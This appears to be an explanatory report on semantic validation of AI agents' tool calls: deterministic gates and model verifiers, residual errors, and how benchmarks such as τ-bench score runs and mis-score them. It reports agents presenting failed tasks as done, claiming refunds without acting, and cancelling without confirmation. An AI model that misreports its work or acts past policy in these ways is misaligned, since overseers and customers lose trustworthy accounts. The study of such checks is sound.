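# How Much Tool-Call Error Remains After Semantic Validation

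## What do semantic checks on tool calls look for, and what is a residual error?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as cancelling the reservation with a certain code. A model can make a well-formed request for the wrong thing, so developers have begun to check calls before they run. Schema validation checks only the form of a call, such as whether the function exists, the required fields are present and a numeric field holds a number. Semantic validation checks whether a well-formed call makes sense and is allowed by the rules, given the stored data, the written policy or the conversation so far. Some errors, called residual errors, pass all of these checks. Because calls that pass take effect, the number and kind of residual errors matter to anyone who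 lets an agent issue refunds or change bookings.

### The agent loop and the place of a check

The model in such a system receives the conversation so far, a list of tools and written instructions, and it responds with either a message or a tool call. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the conversation for the model's next turn, so the model never accesses the customer's records directly.

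*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated airline. A customer wants to fly to a different city on the same day. The agent calls get_reservation_details and learns that the ticket is basic economy, which the airline's policy does not let anyone change, but that the customer bought it less than 24 hours ago. It therefore offers to cancel and rebook. The customer asks it to just cancel, and the agent calls cancel_reservation.

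The lookup only reads the database, but the cancellation is a mutating call, meaning it changes stored data. Mutating calls cause most of the damage, because a wrong cancellation can lose someone their flight while a pointless lookup only wastes a moment. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) lists six mutating tools for this airline, which book a reservation, cancel it, change its flights, passengers or baggage, or send the customer a certificate as compensation. The PolicyGuard system checks only calls to those six tools and lets every read-only call through.

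A semantic check runs after the model proposes a call and before the software executes it. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) contrast this placement with guardrails that inspect an action afterwards. They write that an unauthorised refund is easier to detect than to prevent, but that a business may not be able to tolerate one.

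Two designs are common. A gate is a deterministic rule in code. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define it as a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

that makes no changes of its own and calls no model. When a gate rejects a call, the tool never runs, and the model receives the reason for the rejection in the place where the tool's result would have stood. A verifier is a separate language-model call that judges the proposed action. The one in *PolicyGuard* reads the pending call, the policy text and the conversation, marks each requirement as met or not met, and then passes the call or blocks it with a message of one to three sentences about what is missing. A gate gives the same answer every time for the same inputs, but it covers only what its author put into code. A verifier can follow a conversation, and it can also misread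 one. Either way the agent gets another turn after a block and may repair its plan.

### One cancellation, layer by layer

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel an unused economy ticket on a flight that is still running, and says she booked it this morning. The policy allows a refund on such a ticket only within 24 hours of booking or with travel insurance that covers her reason for cancelling. The record shows that she booked 13 days ago and bought no insurance. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a vendor's demonstration page, describes a similar test case with the same claim and the same 13-day gap.

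The agent accepts what she says and proposes cancel_reservation with her reservation code. The call passes schema validation because the function exists and the code is a string in the right field. Schema validation would have caught a misspelt function name or a missing code. The next layer looks up the code and finds a reservation. This lookup would have caught an invented code, but not a mistyped one that happens to match another booking.

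The next check is eligibility. A gate reads the booking date and the insurance field, regardless of what the customer said, and rejects the call because the booking is 13 days old and uninsured. Reddy and colleagues argue, without testing it, that stern reminders of the rule in the model's instructions could not replace the gate in a case like this, since the model already has the rule right but is using incorrect facts. This seems a little too strong, because an instruction to look up the booking date before every cancellation would address exactly this mistake, provided that the model follows it.

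If she really did book this morning, the call meets the eligibility rule, and the remaining requirements concern the conversation. The policy requires the agent to ask for the reason, list the details of the action and obtain an explicit "yes" before any change to the database. Neither the call nor the reservation record shows whether she had agreed before the call, so only a check that reads the conversation can tell whether the call complies with the policy. Checking some rules takes both the database and the conversation. The database shows whether a customer bought insurance, but whether the insurance covers her cancellation depends on the reason she gave.

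Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in the benchmark's airline policy by hand. They judged that 14 can be checked using only the call's arguments and some fixed arithmetic. The other 29, including all five cancellation rules, require the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup, though they concede that three of these are borderline. Code may still be able to check some of the 29, because a gate with database access can fetch the record itself, whether or not the agent did.

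A stack with these four layers (form, existence, eligibility, confirmation) can still pass calls that a careful clerk would not make. For example, a customer booked this morning and has confirmed that she wants to cancel, and the agent cancels without reading the booking record. The gate checks the record, finds that the cancellation is allowed, and lets the call run. The outcome is right, but the agent relied only on the customer's word and would have made the same call if she had been lying. This is a near-miss, a mutating call that was allowed but that the agent made without the reads needed to know that. An eligibility check does not catch near-misses because it tests only whether the call is allowed. Catching them takes a separate rule, such as the one in the gates of Reddy and colleagues that blocks writes to any record the agent has not read in the current session.

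The other call harms the customer. She made two reservations this morning, one of them by mistake. The agent looks up both, picks the wrong one, recites its details and asks whether to go ahead. She is in a hurry and says yes without comparing the codes. The call has the right form, the reservation exists and is eligible, and the customer has confirmed. She loses the trip she meant to take, although nobody has broken a rule. A verifier that checks the whole conversation might catch the mistake if she had named her destination earlier, but not if she only said "the one from this morning", which describes both reservations.

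### Silent and loud failures

The result of an unchecked violation depends on the tool. Yao and colleagues wrote some of the policy's restrictions into the functions and left the agent to follow the others. If the agent tries to pay with a method that is not in the customer's profile, the function returns an error. If it enters the wrong number of bags to charge for, the function accepts the number without checking it.

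A policy-permissive tool runs any well-formed call, even one that the written policy forbids. A self-enforcing tool rejects calls that break the relevant rules. Reddy and colleagues give an example of each. An airline's cancellation function may check only that the reservation exists before it sets the status to "cancelled". A shop's cancellation function may check that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid, and if either check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing.

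Without the gate, the permissive airline tool cancels the reservation of the customer who booked 13 days ago and returns the updated record, and the agent tells her the cancellation is done. The transcript looks like that of a legitimate cancellation. This is a silent failure, a run that ends in the wrong state although no tool returned an error. A loud failure produces an error message that the model can act on and an operator can find in the logs. Loud failures can also end badly, when the agent gives up or keeps repeating the call, but the error message provides some warning.

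A tool is permissive with respect to a particular rule. The booking function, for example, enforces the rules on payment methods but is permissive about baggage. A gate enforces the missing rule from outside the tool, so Reddy and colleagues conclude that a correct gate is redundant when the tool already enforces that rule.

Silent failures and rule violations are also different. An agent that cancels the reservation the customer wanted to keep fails silently, even though it followed every rule. If it cancels the right reservation before she confirms, it breaks the policy, but the database may still end up exactly as it should be. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their scoring.

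### Residual error

A residual error is an error that remains with every validation layer switched on, including any error the layers themselves cause. The term only has meaning relative to a particular validation stack. Three kinds of residual error need different fixes, and a single failure rate doesn't distinguish between them.

Some errors are outside the scope of every layer, such as the wrongly chosen reservation. Omitted calls are too. If the agent forgets to cancel the second of two bookings, there is no proposed call to check. Kang and colleagues note that an agent can also tell a customer that a refund is on its way without calling any tool. Their verifier runs only on mutating calls, so it does not examine the message. More careful checks in the existing layers would not help with any of these errors. Reducing them would take another layer or a better model.

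Other errors are ones that a layer is meant to catch but misses. A gate may have the 24-hour window coded wrongly, or a verifier may accept "I suppose so" as explicit consent. A rule can also be lost when a policy is turned into checks. Kang and colleagues had a language model convert the airline policy into checklists for their verifier. When they compared the two by hand, they found that the checklists omitted the ban on changing cabin class once the customer has flown any part of the trip. The verifier in their main design also receives the full policy text, so it could still apply the missing rule. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open, so if a gate's code crashes, the call goes ahead. They chose this to keep a bug in a gate from stopping legitimate work, but the same bug can let a violation through.

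The layers also cause errors. The simplest is the false block, in which a layer rejects a correct call. The checklist just mentioned lists three free bags for gold members in business class, but the policy allows four, so a verifier that relied on the checklist could reject a correct booking. After a false block, an agent may drop a request it should have fulfilled, or change correct arguments until a call passes. If a new gate prevents ten bad cancellations but blocks ten good ones, and no agent recovers from a false block, the number of failed tasks may stay the same, although different customers are affected.

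A run can still fail after a gate correctly blocks a call. For example, the gate stops the forbidden cancellation, but the agent keeps submitting the same call instead of explaining the rule to the customer. This failure shouldn't count against the gate, since the run would have failed without it too. It fits better with the errors that no layer can catch, because the gate blocked the forbidden write and wasn't designed to find a compliant plan. Which errors belong in that group depends on the stack. Cancelling without confirmation is out of reach for gates that check only the database, but it counts as a miss once a verifier reads the dialogue.

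### The airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from one family of tests made by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes revised versions of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and adds tasks set at a telecom company.

| Domain | Stored data | Agent's tools | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
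| Airline | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 6 mutating, 6 read-only | 50 |
| Retail | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 7 mutating, 6 read-only | 115 |
| Telecom | 5 plans, 9 lines, 4 customers | 6 mutating, 7 read-only | 114 |

In each task, a second language model plays the customer from a script that sets out who the customer is, what they want and what they will accept. The benchmark scores each run largely by the state at the end. One retail customer wants to remove an air purifier from an order and, if that is impossible, will accept cancelling the whole order, but only for a refund to a gift card. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse a request that the policy forbids. In the other 26, the agent has to make a change.

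In the telecom domain, the customer has tools too, 30 of them, which operate a simulated phone. In one task, the phone shows no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can't operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through both repairs. Checks on the agent's calls don't cover what the customer does with the phone, so they address less of what can go wrong than in other domains.

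The benchmark has faults that could affect small differences in scores. Barres and colleagues had people annotate sample conversations and found that the simulated customers made errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telecom ones. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton University site, lists known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the first version, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. Sierra (2026) released a successor in March, and the announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, reports further corrections to all three domains after outside audits. Two studies that report results on the airline tasks may therefore have used somewhat different versions of them. Many of the studies also tested models older than those in use in late 2026, and all of them used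 simulated customers.

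## Should a run be scored by its calls or by the state it leaves?

A benchmark has to score an agent's run on a test task as a pass or a fail. Call matching compares the run's tool calls with a reference list, while final-state scoring compares only the data the run leaves with a reference state. For tasks that change stored data, final-state scoring is better because several sequences of calls can lead to the same correct result. It is also well suited to studying semantic checks. If a gate rejects an agent's first call and the agent then makes the right one, the rejected call has changed nothing and does not count against the run, whereas strict call matching might treat it as an error. Final-state scorers still make mistakes. When experts reread 112 scored runs on retail tasks, they disagreed with about one verdict in ten.

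### Matching calls with a reference

The single-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public ranking of models by how well they write tool calls, uses the simplest form of call matching. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in New York, for which the reference call is get_weather(city="New York"). The model receives the question and a description of the function, and writes a call. The scorer parses this call into a syntax tree, the nested structure that a programming language builds from code, so that spacing makes no difference. It then compares the function name and arguments with the reference, without running the call.

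Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, give the rules of such a comparison one by one. Their benchmark has 145 tasks that use live Korean government data services. A call matches the reference if it meets five conditions:

- The function name is identical.
- Every required argument is present.
- There are no unexpected arguments.
- Each value has the declared type, under the same kind of type check as in BFCL.
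- The values equal the reference values, for those arguments that the task marks for comparison.

This method takes little compute, produces the same result every time and identifies the exact argument that was wrong. It works well for tasks that need one call, but for longer tasks the scorer also needs a rule for comparing lists of calls. Kim and colleagues use a water tank to show how such rules fail. Suppose the tank starts empty and the reference is one call, fillTank(amount=20).

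| Calls in the run | Contains the reference call | Same list as the reference | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| 10, then 10 | No | No | 20 |
| 20, then 10 | Yes | No | 30 |

The run with two calls of 10 leaves the tank in the correct state but fails both the lenient and the strict comparison. The run with calls of 20 and then 10 overfills the tank, yet it passes a lenient scorer that only checks whether the reference call appears somewhere in the run. A strict scorer that compares whole lists would fail the run that overfills the tank, but it would also fail the two calls of 10. To score these runs correctly, the scorer would have to add up the amounts, which means simulating the tank. A similar error to overfilling occurs in customer service when an agent cancels the right reservation and then a second one that the customer wanted to keep.

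Kim and colleagues decide success by the outcome and use the calls to measure quality. Their action score is the average of correctness and efficiency. Correctness is the share of reference calls that appear anywhere in the run. Efficiency is the average of two numbers, the share of calls that are not redundant duplicates and the ratio of calls needed to calls made. The run that overfilled the tank would score 1 for correctness. Neither of its two calls duplicates the other and only one was necessary, so its efficiency would be (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, provided that the task's limit allows two calls. Its action score would be 0.875 despite the wrong result, but that score would not count, because the benchmark averages action scores only over tasks that the model solved.

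The two measures rank real models differently. GPT-5.1 had the highest action score of the tested models, 0.59, but solved 37% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an action score of 0.43 and solved 47%. The action scores are not strictly comparable, because the models solved different tasks.

### Comparing the data at the end

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench around final-state scoring. One of its simulated customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchanges, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The return saves her $54.04 and the exchanges save her $41.64. The reference therefore contains one mutating call, which returns the bottle and refunds her credit card.

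To score a run, the software applies the reference calls to a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. Kim and colleagues adopted this method and compare the databases by their SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints that change if any of the data changes. They also start a new server for each task so that nothing carries over from the previous run. The agent may look up any data during a run, since lookups don't change the database.

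The database doesn't show whether Mei heard the two amounts, so τ-bench has a second check. It searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the databases are identical and r_output is 1 if the messages contain every required string. Both are otherwise 0. An agent that returns the right bottle and forgets to mention $41.64 gets nothing, and so does one that returns the wrong item.

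Comparing a run's final state with a reference only works if each task has one correct final state. If the script doesn't say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may pick one card in one run and another in the next, and only one choice will match the reference. Yao and colleagues tried to remove such ambiguities by rewriting the scripts after trial runs. They ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those with few or no successes.

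τ²-bench can also check for particular calls, for information given to the customer, and for statements about the conversation that a language model judges true or false. Each task has a field that lists which of these checks count towards its reward. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, note that most tasks leave the checks on calls and communication out of the main reward. Many policy rules about the conversation therefore never affect a τ²-bench score.

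The agent's own account of what it did would be a poor basis for scoring a run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers 9,876 runs by eight models from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. It classifies 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs as false successes, in which the agent presented the task as done. The share was only 3% in telecom.

### Checks along the way

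In the multi-turn part of BFCL, the model's calls run in simulated systems, and the scorer compares the state of those systems with a reference after each of the user's turns. This method accepts different sequences of calls within a turn if they reach the same state, and it shows at which turn the run went wrong. It is stricter than a single comparison at the end, because an agent that makes a mistake in one turn and repairs it in the next still fails.

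Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, score a run by its events. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The scenario has four milestones, which are events that must occur:

1. The phone's settings change so that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
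3. The agent calls send_message with the right arguments, after both of those.
4. The message database then holds a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text.

Two of these milestones concern stored data and the other two concern calls. The scorer gives each pairing of a milestone and a turn a similarity between 0 and 1. It then matches milestones to turns, in the required order, so that the average similarity is as high as possible. A run that does only part of the task gets partial credit.

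A minefield is an event that must not occur. In one scenario the user's request depends on the current time, but Lu and colleagues have removed the tool that reports it. GPT-4 invented a timestamp and passed it to a function that computes the difference between two times. Any call to that function was a minefield, since the agent had no way to know the right argument. The full score is

score = M × I,

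where M is the average similarity to the milestones and I is 1 if no minefield event occurred and 0 if one did. A single forbidden event cancels all the credit.

Rules about events could expose some errors that don't affect the final state. In a near-miss, an agent cancels a booking without reading it first but leaves the same database as a careful run. A milestone that requires the agent to read the booking before cancelling would distinguish the two. But someone has to write the milestones. Two experts wrote the 1,032 scenarios in ToolSandbox, with one drafting and the other playing the agent to test the draft. A badly chosen milestone can also penalize harmless differences, as call matching does. For example, an agent could lose credit for skipping a contact search even though the user had dictated the phone number.

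Lu and colleagues criticise τ-bench for accepting only one predetermined sequence of actions. Their criticism is wrong for lookups, which the agent can make freely, but nearly right for mutating calls, because the shop's policy lets an agent modify or cancel a pending order only once, so a wrong change may be impossible to undo.

### Success in every trial

The agent and the simulated customer both vary their words from one run to the next, so the same agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

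C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure.

An agent that succeeds in three of four trials has a pass^1 of 3/4, the ordinary success rate. Its pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs of trials contain no failure. Its pass^4 is 0, because one of the four trials failed. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. For this agent, pass@2 is 1, because every pair includes a success.

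Two agents each attempt four tasks, with four trials per task. The first succeeds in three trials of every task. The second succeeds in every trial of three tasks and fails every trial of the fourth. Both have a pass^1 of 75%, but the first has a pass^4 of 0 and the second a pass^4 of 75%. An operator could send the kind of task the second agent fails to human staff, but the first agent might fail on any request. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25% on the retail tasks of τ-bench.

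The effect of a scorer error on pass^k also depends on whether the error recurs in every trial. A wrong answer key fails a correct agent every time, so it lowers pass^1 and pass^4 by the same amount. Errors that occur in only some trials lower pass^k more as k rises. If a scorer wrongly failed a random 7% of a perfect agent's trials, the agent's pass^1 would be 93% and its pass^4 about 75%.

### The 2026 validity audit

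*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's database comparison as an unambiguous criterion that removes subjectivity. The comparison is objective, but a person chose the reference state and may have made a mistake or overlooked another good outcome.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) examined how often tool-calling agents' runs are scored incorrectly, using 496 runs from four benchmarks, one per task. Three experts reviewed the complete records, including tool results and data changes, and decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%.

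| Benchmark | Method of scoring | Runs | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database hash and language assertions | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge compares the answer with reference claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Call matching and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

τ²-bench comes out best, but the table is not a clean contest between methods. The tasks differ, and so do the agents, since Kimi-K2.6 produced the τ²-bench runs and MiniMax-M2.7 produced the rest. With 112 runs, chance alone leaves room for a true error rate on τ²-bench anywhere between about 6% and 17%. The experts may have made errors as well. The review took 89 hours of their time in total, or 10.8 minutes per run, and if all three read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it. Vaghasiya and colleagues also offer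 a benchmark of their own as a replacement, which gives them a reason to look for faults in the others.

In BFCL, comparing states was itself a source of error. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn tasks, 25 of which the official scorer had marked as failed. In 20 of those failures the simulator's state did not match the reference, and in the other five the model had returned an empty response. An exact comparison of states treats all mismatches alike. Some were real failures, in which the agent had left out a required action, but others came from a difference in punctuation, from fields unrelated to the request, or from a scorer that stopped before the agent had corrected its mistake.

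Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-bench retail, eight were false failures, in which the experts judged a failed run successful. In the example that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe, the agent made all five expected calls and left the database in the correct final state. The user was cancelling two flight reservations and asked what his other upcoming flights cost in total. The agent added the two that remained, $402 and $306, and answered $708. The scorer failed the run because it searched the agent's message for "1628", a mistaken total in the answer key that included the reservations he was cancelling. Vaghasiya and colleagues present this as a retail task, but it is about an airline, so they seem to have mislabeled it.

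The other three disagreements were false passes. In one, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred him to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the reference database contained no returns either, and no other check required one. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not explain why the reference had no returns. If the shop's policy forbade them, the agent was right to leave the data alone, and the experts' verdict is questionable. But the scorer could not distinguish a justified refusal from an agent giving up.

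The same weakness affects 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The agent should refuse in these tasks, so one that never changed anything would match the reference database. A semantic gate that blocked every mutating call would also get those 24 databases right, so its false blocks would lower the score only on the other 26 tasks.

The official scorer produced eight false failures and three false passes, so it understated this agent's success by five runs in 112, or about 4.5 percentage points. A count of residual errors based on these scores would include errors that never happened, because of the false failures, while omitting real ones that were passed.

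Another problem is that scores on LiveMCPBench vary widely between runs of the same setup. The benchmark tests agents on large collections of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same setup of 95 tasks 23 times, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. For each task, one call to a language model writes a new list of criteria and a second call judges the run against them, so the same behaviour can face a stricter list in one run than in the next. The default judge was GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than the judge recommended in the benchmark's paper.

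The agent also behaved differently in each of the 23 runs, so the judge accounts for only part of the spread. If a coin that lands heads 69.4% of the time were tossed 95 times, the percentage of heads would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The benchmark's scores varied about as much, as if no task were reliably easy or hard. Separating the judge's share would require scoring the same recorded runs repeatedly, which Vaghasiya and colleagues suggest but did not do. A database comparison would add no variation of its own, since it always gives the same final data the same verdict.

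### State predicates first, a model judge second

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose Tool-Veritas, a scorer that puts tests of the final data first and limits what a language model judge may decide. The tests are state predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether a calendar event exists or whether a record has a certain value. If any required predicate is false, the run fails, and the judge can't overturn that failure. The judge handles only matters that predicates can't express reliably, such as whether the agent followed a conversational rule or confirmed the result properly. Tool-Veritas also lets an agent correct a call after a tool error, within limits, and records first-attempt success separately from success after a repair.

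Predicates would fix several of the faults the audit found. A predicate can ignore an irrelevant field, accept two different baggage counts or require that both orders show a return. But predicates check only what somebody thought to write down. If an agent returns both orders and also changes the customer's address, a full database hash will differ from the reference, but two predicates about returns will still be true. A careful author would add a predicate requiring that nothing else has changed.

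In a test of the design, six models attempted 70 tasks each, and experts graded all 420 runs. The experts agreed with Tool-Veritas on 401 runs, or 95.5%. The other 19 were all runs that Tool-Veritas failed and the experts passed, so the experts found no false passes among the 346 runs that Tool-Veritas passed. The judge had little effect on this result, since the predicates alone passed 348 runs and the judge failed only two of those.

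These figures are better than those for the four audited benchmarks, but the tasks and most of the models were different, and the designers chose both. Vaghasiya and colleagues accept that this is evidence for the design and not a controlled comparison. The errors also varied by model. Tool-Veritas matched the experts' verdicts on every run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it failed six runs by GPT-4o mini that the experts had passed. The experts passed 64 of 70 runs each for GPT-4o mini, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5, while Tool-Veritas passed 58, 61 and 62. A scorer that is too strict can therefore create a gap between models that people would rate as equal. The same could happen when comparing one agent with and without a semantic check, if the check changes how the agent words or formats its work.

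*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scorer for personal assistants that handle files, calendars and email. Each task has a set of acceptable final states, and the agent must reach one of them while preserving relevant existing data. A program checks the result, and a model judge is used only if that program crashes, times out or can't read a field it needs.

### Corrected task sets

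A better scoring method doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand. They concluded that errors in the tasks limited scores to roughly 70% in airline and 92% in retail, however good the agent. They also found that customer scripts left out necessary details in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. One script told the customer to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and the reference accepted only one.

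Cuadron and colleagues' corrected set, τ-Bench Verified, keeps the tasks and fixes their errors. Some references had the wrong gift card or passenger names. Others broke the written policy. One exchanged a retail item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option, and another sent an airline passenger a certificate without first making the required change or cancellation. In some tasks, the policy allowed several outcomes but the reference included only one, so they listed the alternatives. For example, an agent could now add either no bags or three free ones. They also filled in missing details in the customers' scripts.

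The corrections raised the scores of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open model from 2025, from 49.3% to 58.5% on the airline tasks and from 64.3% to 66.9% on the retail tasks, with no change to the agent. Some of this gain came from clearer scripts making the tasks easier, rather than from removing scoring errors. The corrections also made Cuadron and colleagues' own safeguard look more effective, since it added 4.7 points to Claude Sonnet 4's airline score on the original tasks and 8.2 points on the corrected ones.

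They found the same faults in the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, which have since received repairs too. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports more than 75 task fixes for those two domains in the latest release its experiments used. Keren and colleagues tested models on a corrected edition, τ²-Bench (Verified). Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* instead drops the 24 airline tasks with known problems. That leaves 26 tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points in a single run.

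Most of this repair work starts from failures, so it is better at finding false failures than false passes. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous scripts among the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo rarely solved. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two manual reviews of the airline tasks with reviews by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models were instructed to stop if the run had not failed, so their reviews would never identify a task that lets a bad run pass. Successive corrections may therefore raise scores while leaving the false passes in place.

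New tasks need the same attention. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) has 580 τ-bench-style tasks with emotional customers, across ten domains. Its developers validated the reference solutions by replaying them in software and also reviewed every task by hand. The manual review found that 101 tasks (17%) needed correction.

### Scores in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the best models were scoring close to the maximum in the older domains. Sierra (2026) reports that frontier models routinely exceed 80% pass^1 on airline, retail and telecom. The leaderboard runs collected in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, from models such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 78% success in airline, 78% in retail and 89% in telecom. Zeng and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on generated tasks that they scored by final state, and its τ²-bench score rose from 40.7%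 to 79.5%. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of test results, lists the benchmark as saturated.

τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, adds a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. The release has 375 tasks across its four domains, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026). In early March 2026, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort had the best banking result, at 25.5% pass^1 and 9.3% pass^4. Even when Sierra gave the agent the right documents, pass^1 reached only about 40%. By May 13, 2026, the best pass^1 was 37.4%, according to Barres (2026). That figure predates the strongest models in use in October 2026.

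Keren and colleagues made the original domains harder by generating new tasks with more varied sequences of calls, vaguer customers and misleading records. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82% to 94% on the corrected τ²-bench domains, depending on the domain and which model played the customer, and 28% to 61% on the new tasks. Faulty tasks could explain part of the drop, so they had an agent with partial hints solve each base task, which is evidence that a solution existed.

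Scores on the older domains are high, so scoring errors matter more there. In the leaderboard runs, 22% of retail runs were recorded as failures. In the audit, 7% of retail runs were false failures. The two sets come from different models and perhaps different versions of the tasks, but if the audit's rate applied to the leaderboard, about a third of the recorded retail failures would be scoring errors, which a semantic check could not prevent.

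## How can the effect of one validation layer be isolated?

To isolate the effect of a validation layer, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the layer and compare the results task by task. Comparing only overall success rates is not enough, because a layer that fixes some runs can break others, and an agent may by chance pass a task it failed earlier. If several layers catch the same errors, each layer's measured effect depends on the order in which researchers add them. Scoring errors also distort the comparison, especially if the layer changes which kinds of failure occur.

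### Failures fixed and failures caused

The basic accounting is

residual failures = baseline failures − failures fixed + failures caused.

In a hypothetical case, an agent attempts 200 tasks once each without checks and fails 80. It then attempts the same tasks with the checks on.

| | Passes with checks | Fails with checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes without checks | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Fails without checks | 22 | 58 | 80 |
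| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

The checks fixed 22 of the 80 baseline failures and caused 8 new ones, which leaves 80 − 22 + 8 = 66. Gross removal is the share of baseline failures that the checks fixed, 22/80 = 27.5%. Net removal subtracts the new failures, which gives (22 − 8)/80 = 17.5%. An operator can use net removal to see how much the service improves. A developer needs both counts, because the eight new failures might all come from one overly strict gate that is easy to correct.

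Kang and colleagues report real counts of this kind for their verifier. They tested three agents on 50 airline tasks and counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four trials. Without the verifier, 67 of the 150 agent-task pairs failed. With it, 20 of those passed, but five pairs that had passed without it failed, leaving 52 failures. Gross removal was 30% and net removal was 22%.

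### Luck and repeated trials

The counts of 22 and 8 in the invented case are unreliable because each task had only one run per condition. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time and the check has no effect on it. In a quarter of paired runs, the agent will fail without the check and pass with it, which looks like a fix. In another quarter, the opposite will happen, which looks like harm. If 32 of the 200 tasks were like this, they would produce about eight apparent fixes and eight apparent harms. The invented result could then come from a check that really fixed 14 failures and caused none. On average, these chance changes cancel out in the net figure, but they inflate both gross removal and the count of new failures.

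An agent's score can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each agent, and in one case the scores varied more at temperature 0 than at 0.6. It warns that a gain of three percentage points in a single run could be pure chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark in which the single-run success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers five runs of each of 432 combinations of agent configuration and task, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same combination. In the airline test by Reddy and colleagues, the success rate rose by five points even on the tasks where no gate fired.

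The usual remedy is to run each task several times in each condition and take the difference between its two success rates. Comparing each task with itself removes the effect of the large differences in difficulty between tasks. Reddy and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without gates, through the same code. To get a 95% confidence interval, they drew 50 tasks at random with replacement, averaged their differences, repeated this 20,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the averages.

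They resampled tasks rather than runs because the five trials of one task tend to resemble each other. A gate that fixes a task in all five trials provides good evidence about that task but only one observation about how many other tasks it would help. In a small example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, but the entire lead came from one task, where the advantage was 0.300. The developer reran everything three times and treated the results as five observations, not fifteen.

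Running more trials per task reduces uncertainty only up to a point. Reddy and colleagues repeated their experiment with new random seeds and 15 trials per task. The 95% interval for the gain was 17.2 points wide with both five and 15 trials, so most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between tasks. Adding new tasks would help narrow the interval and show whether the gates work beyond the benchmark, since Reddy and colleagues evaluated them on a single set of tasks.

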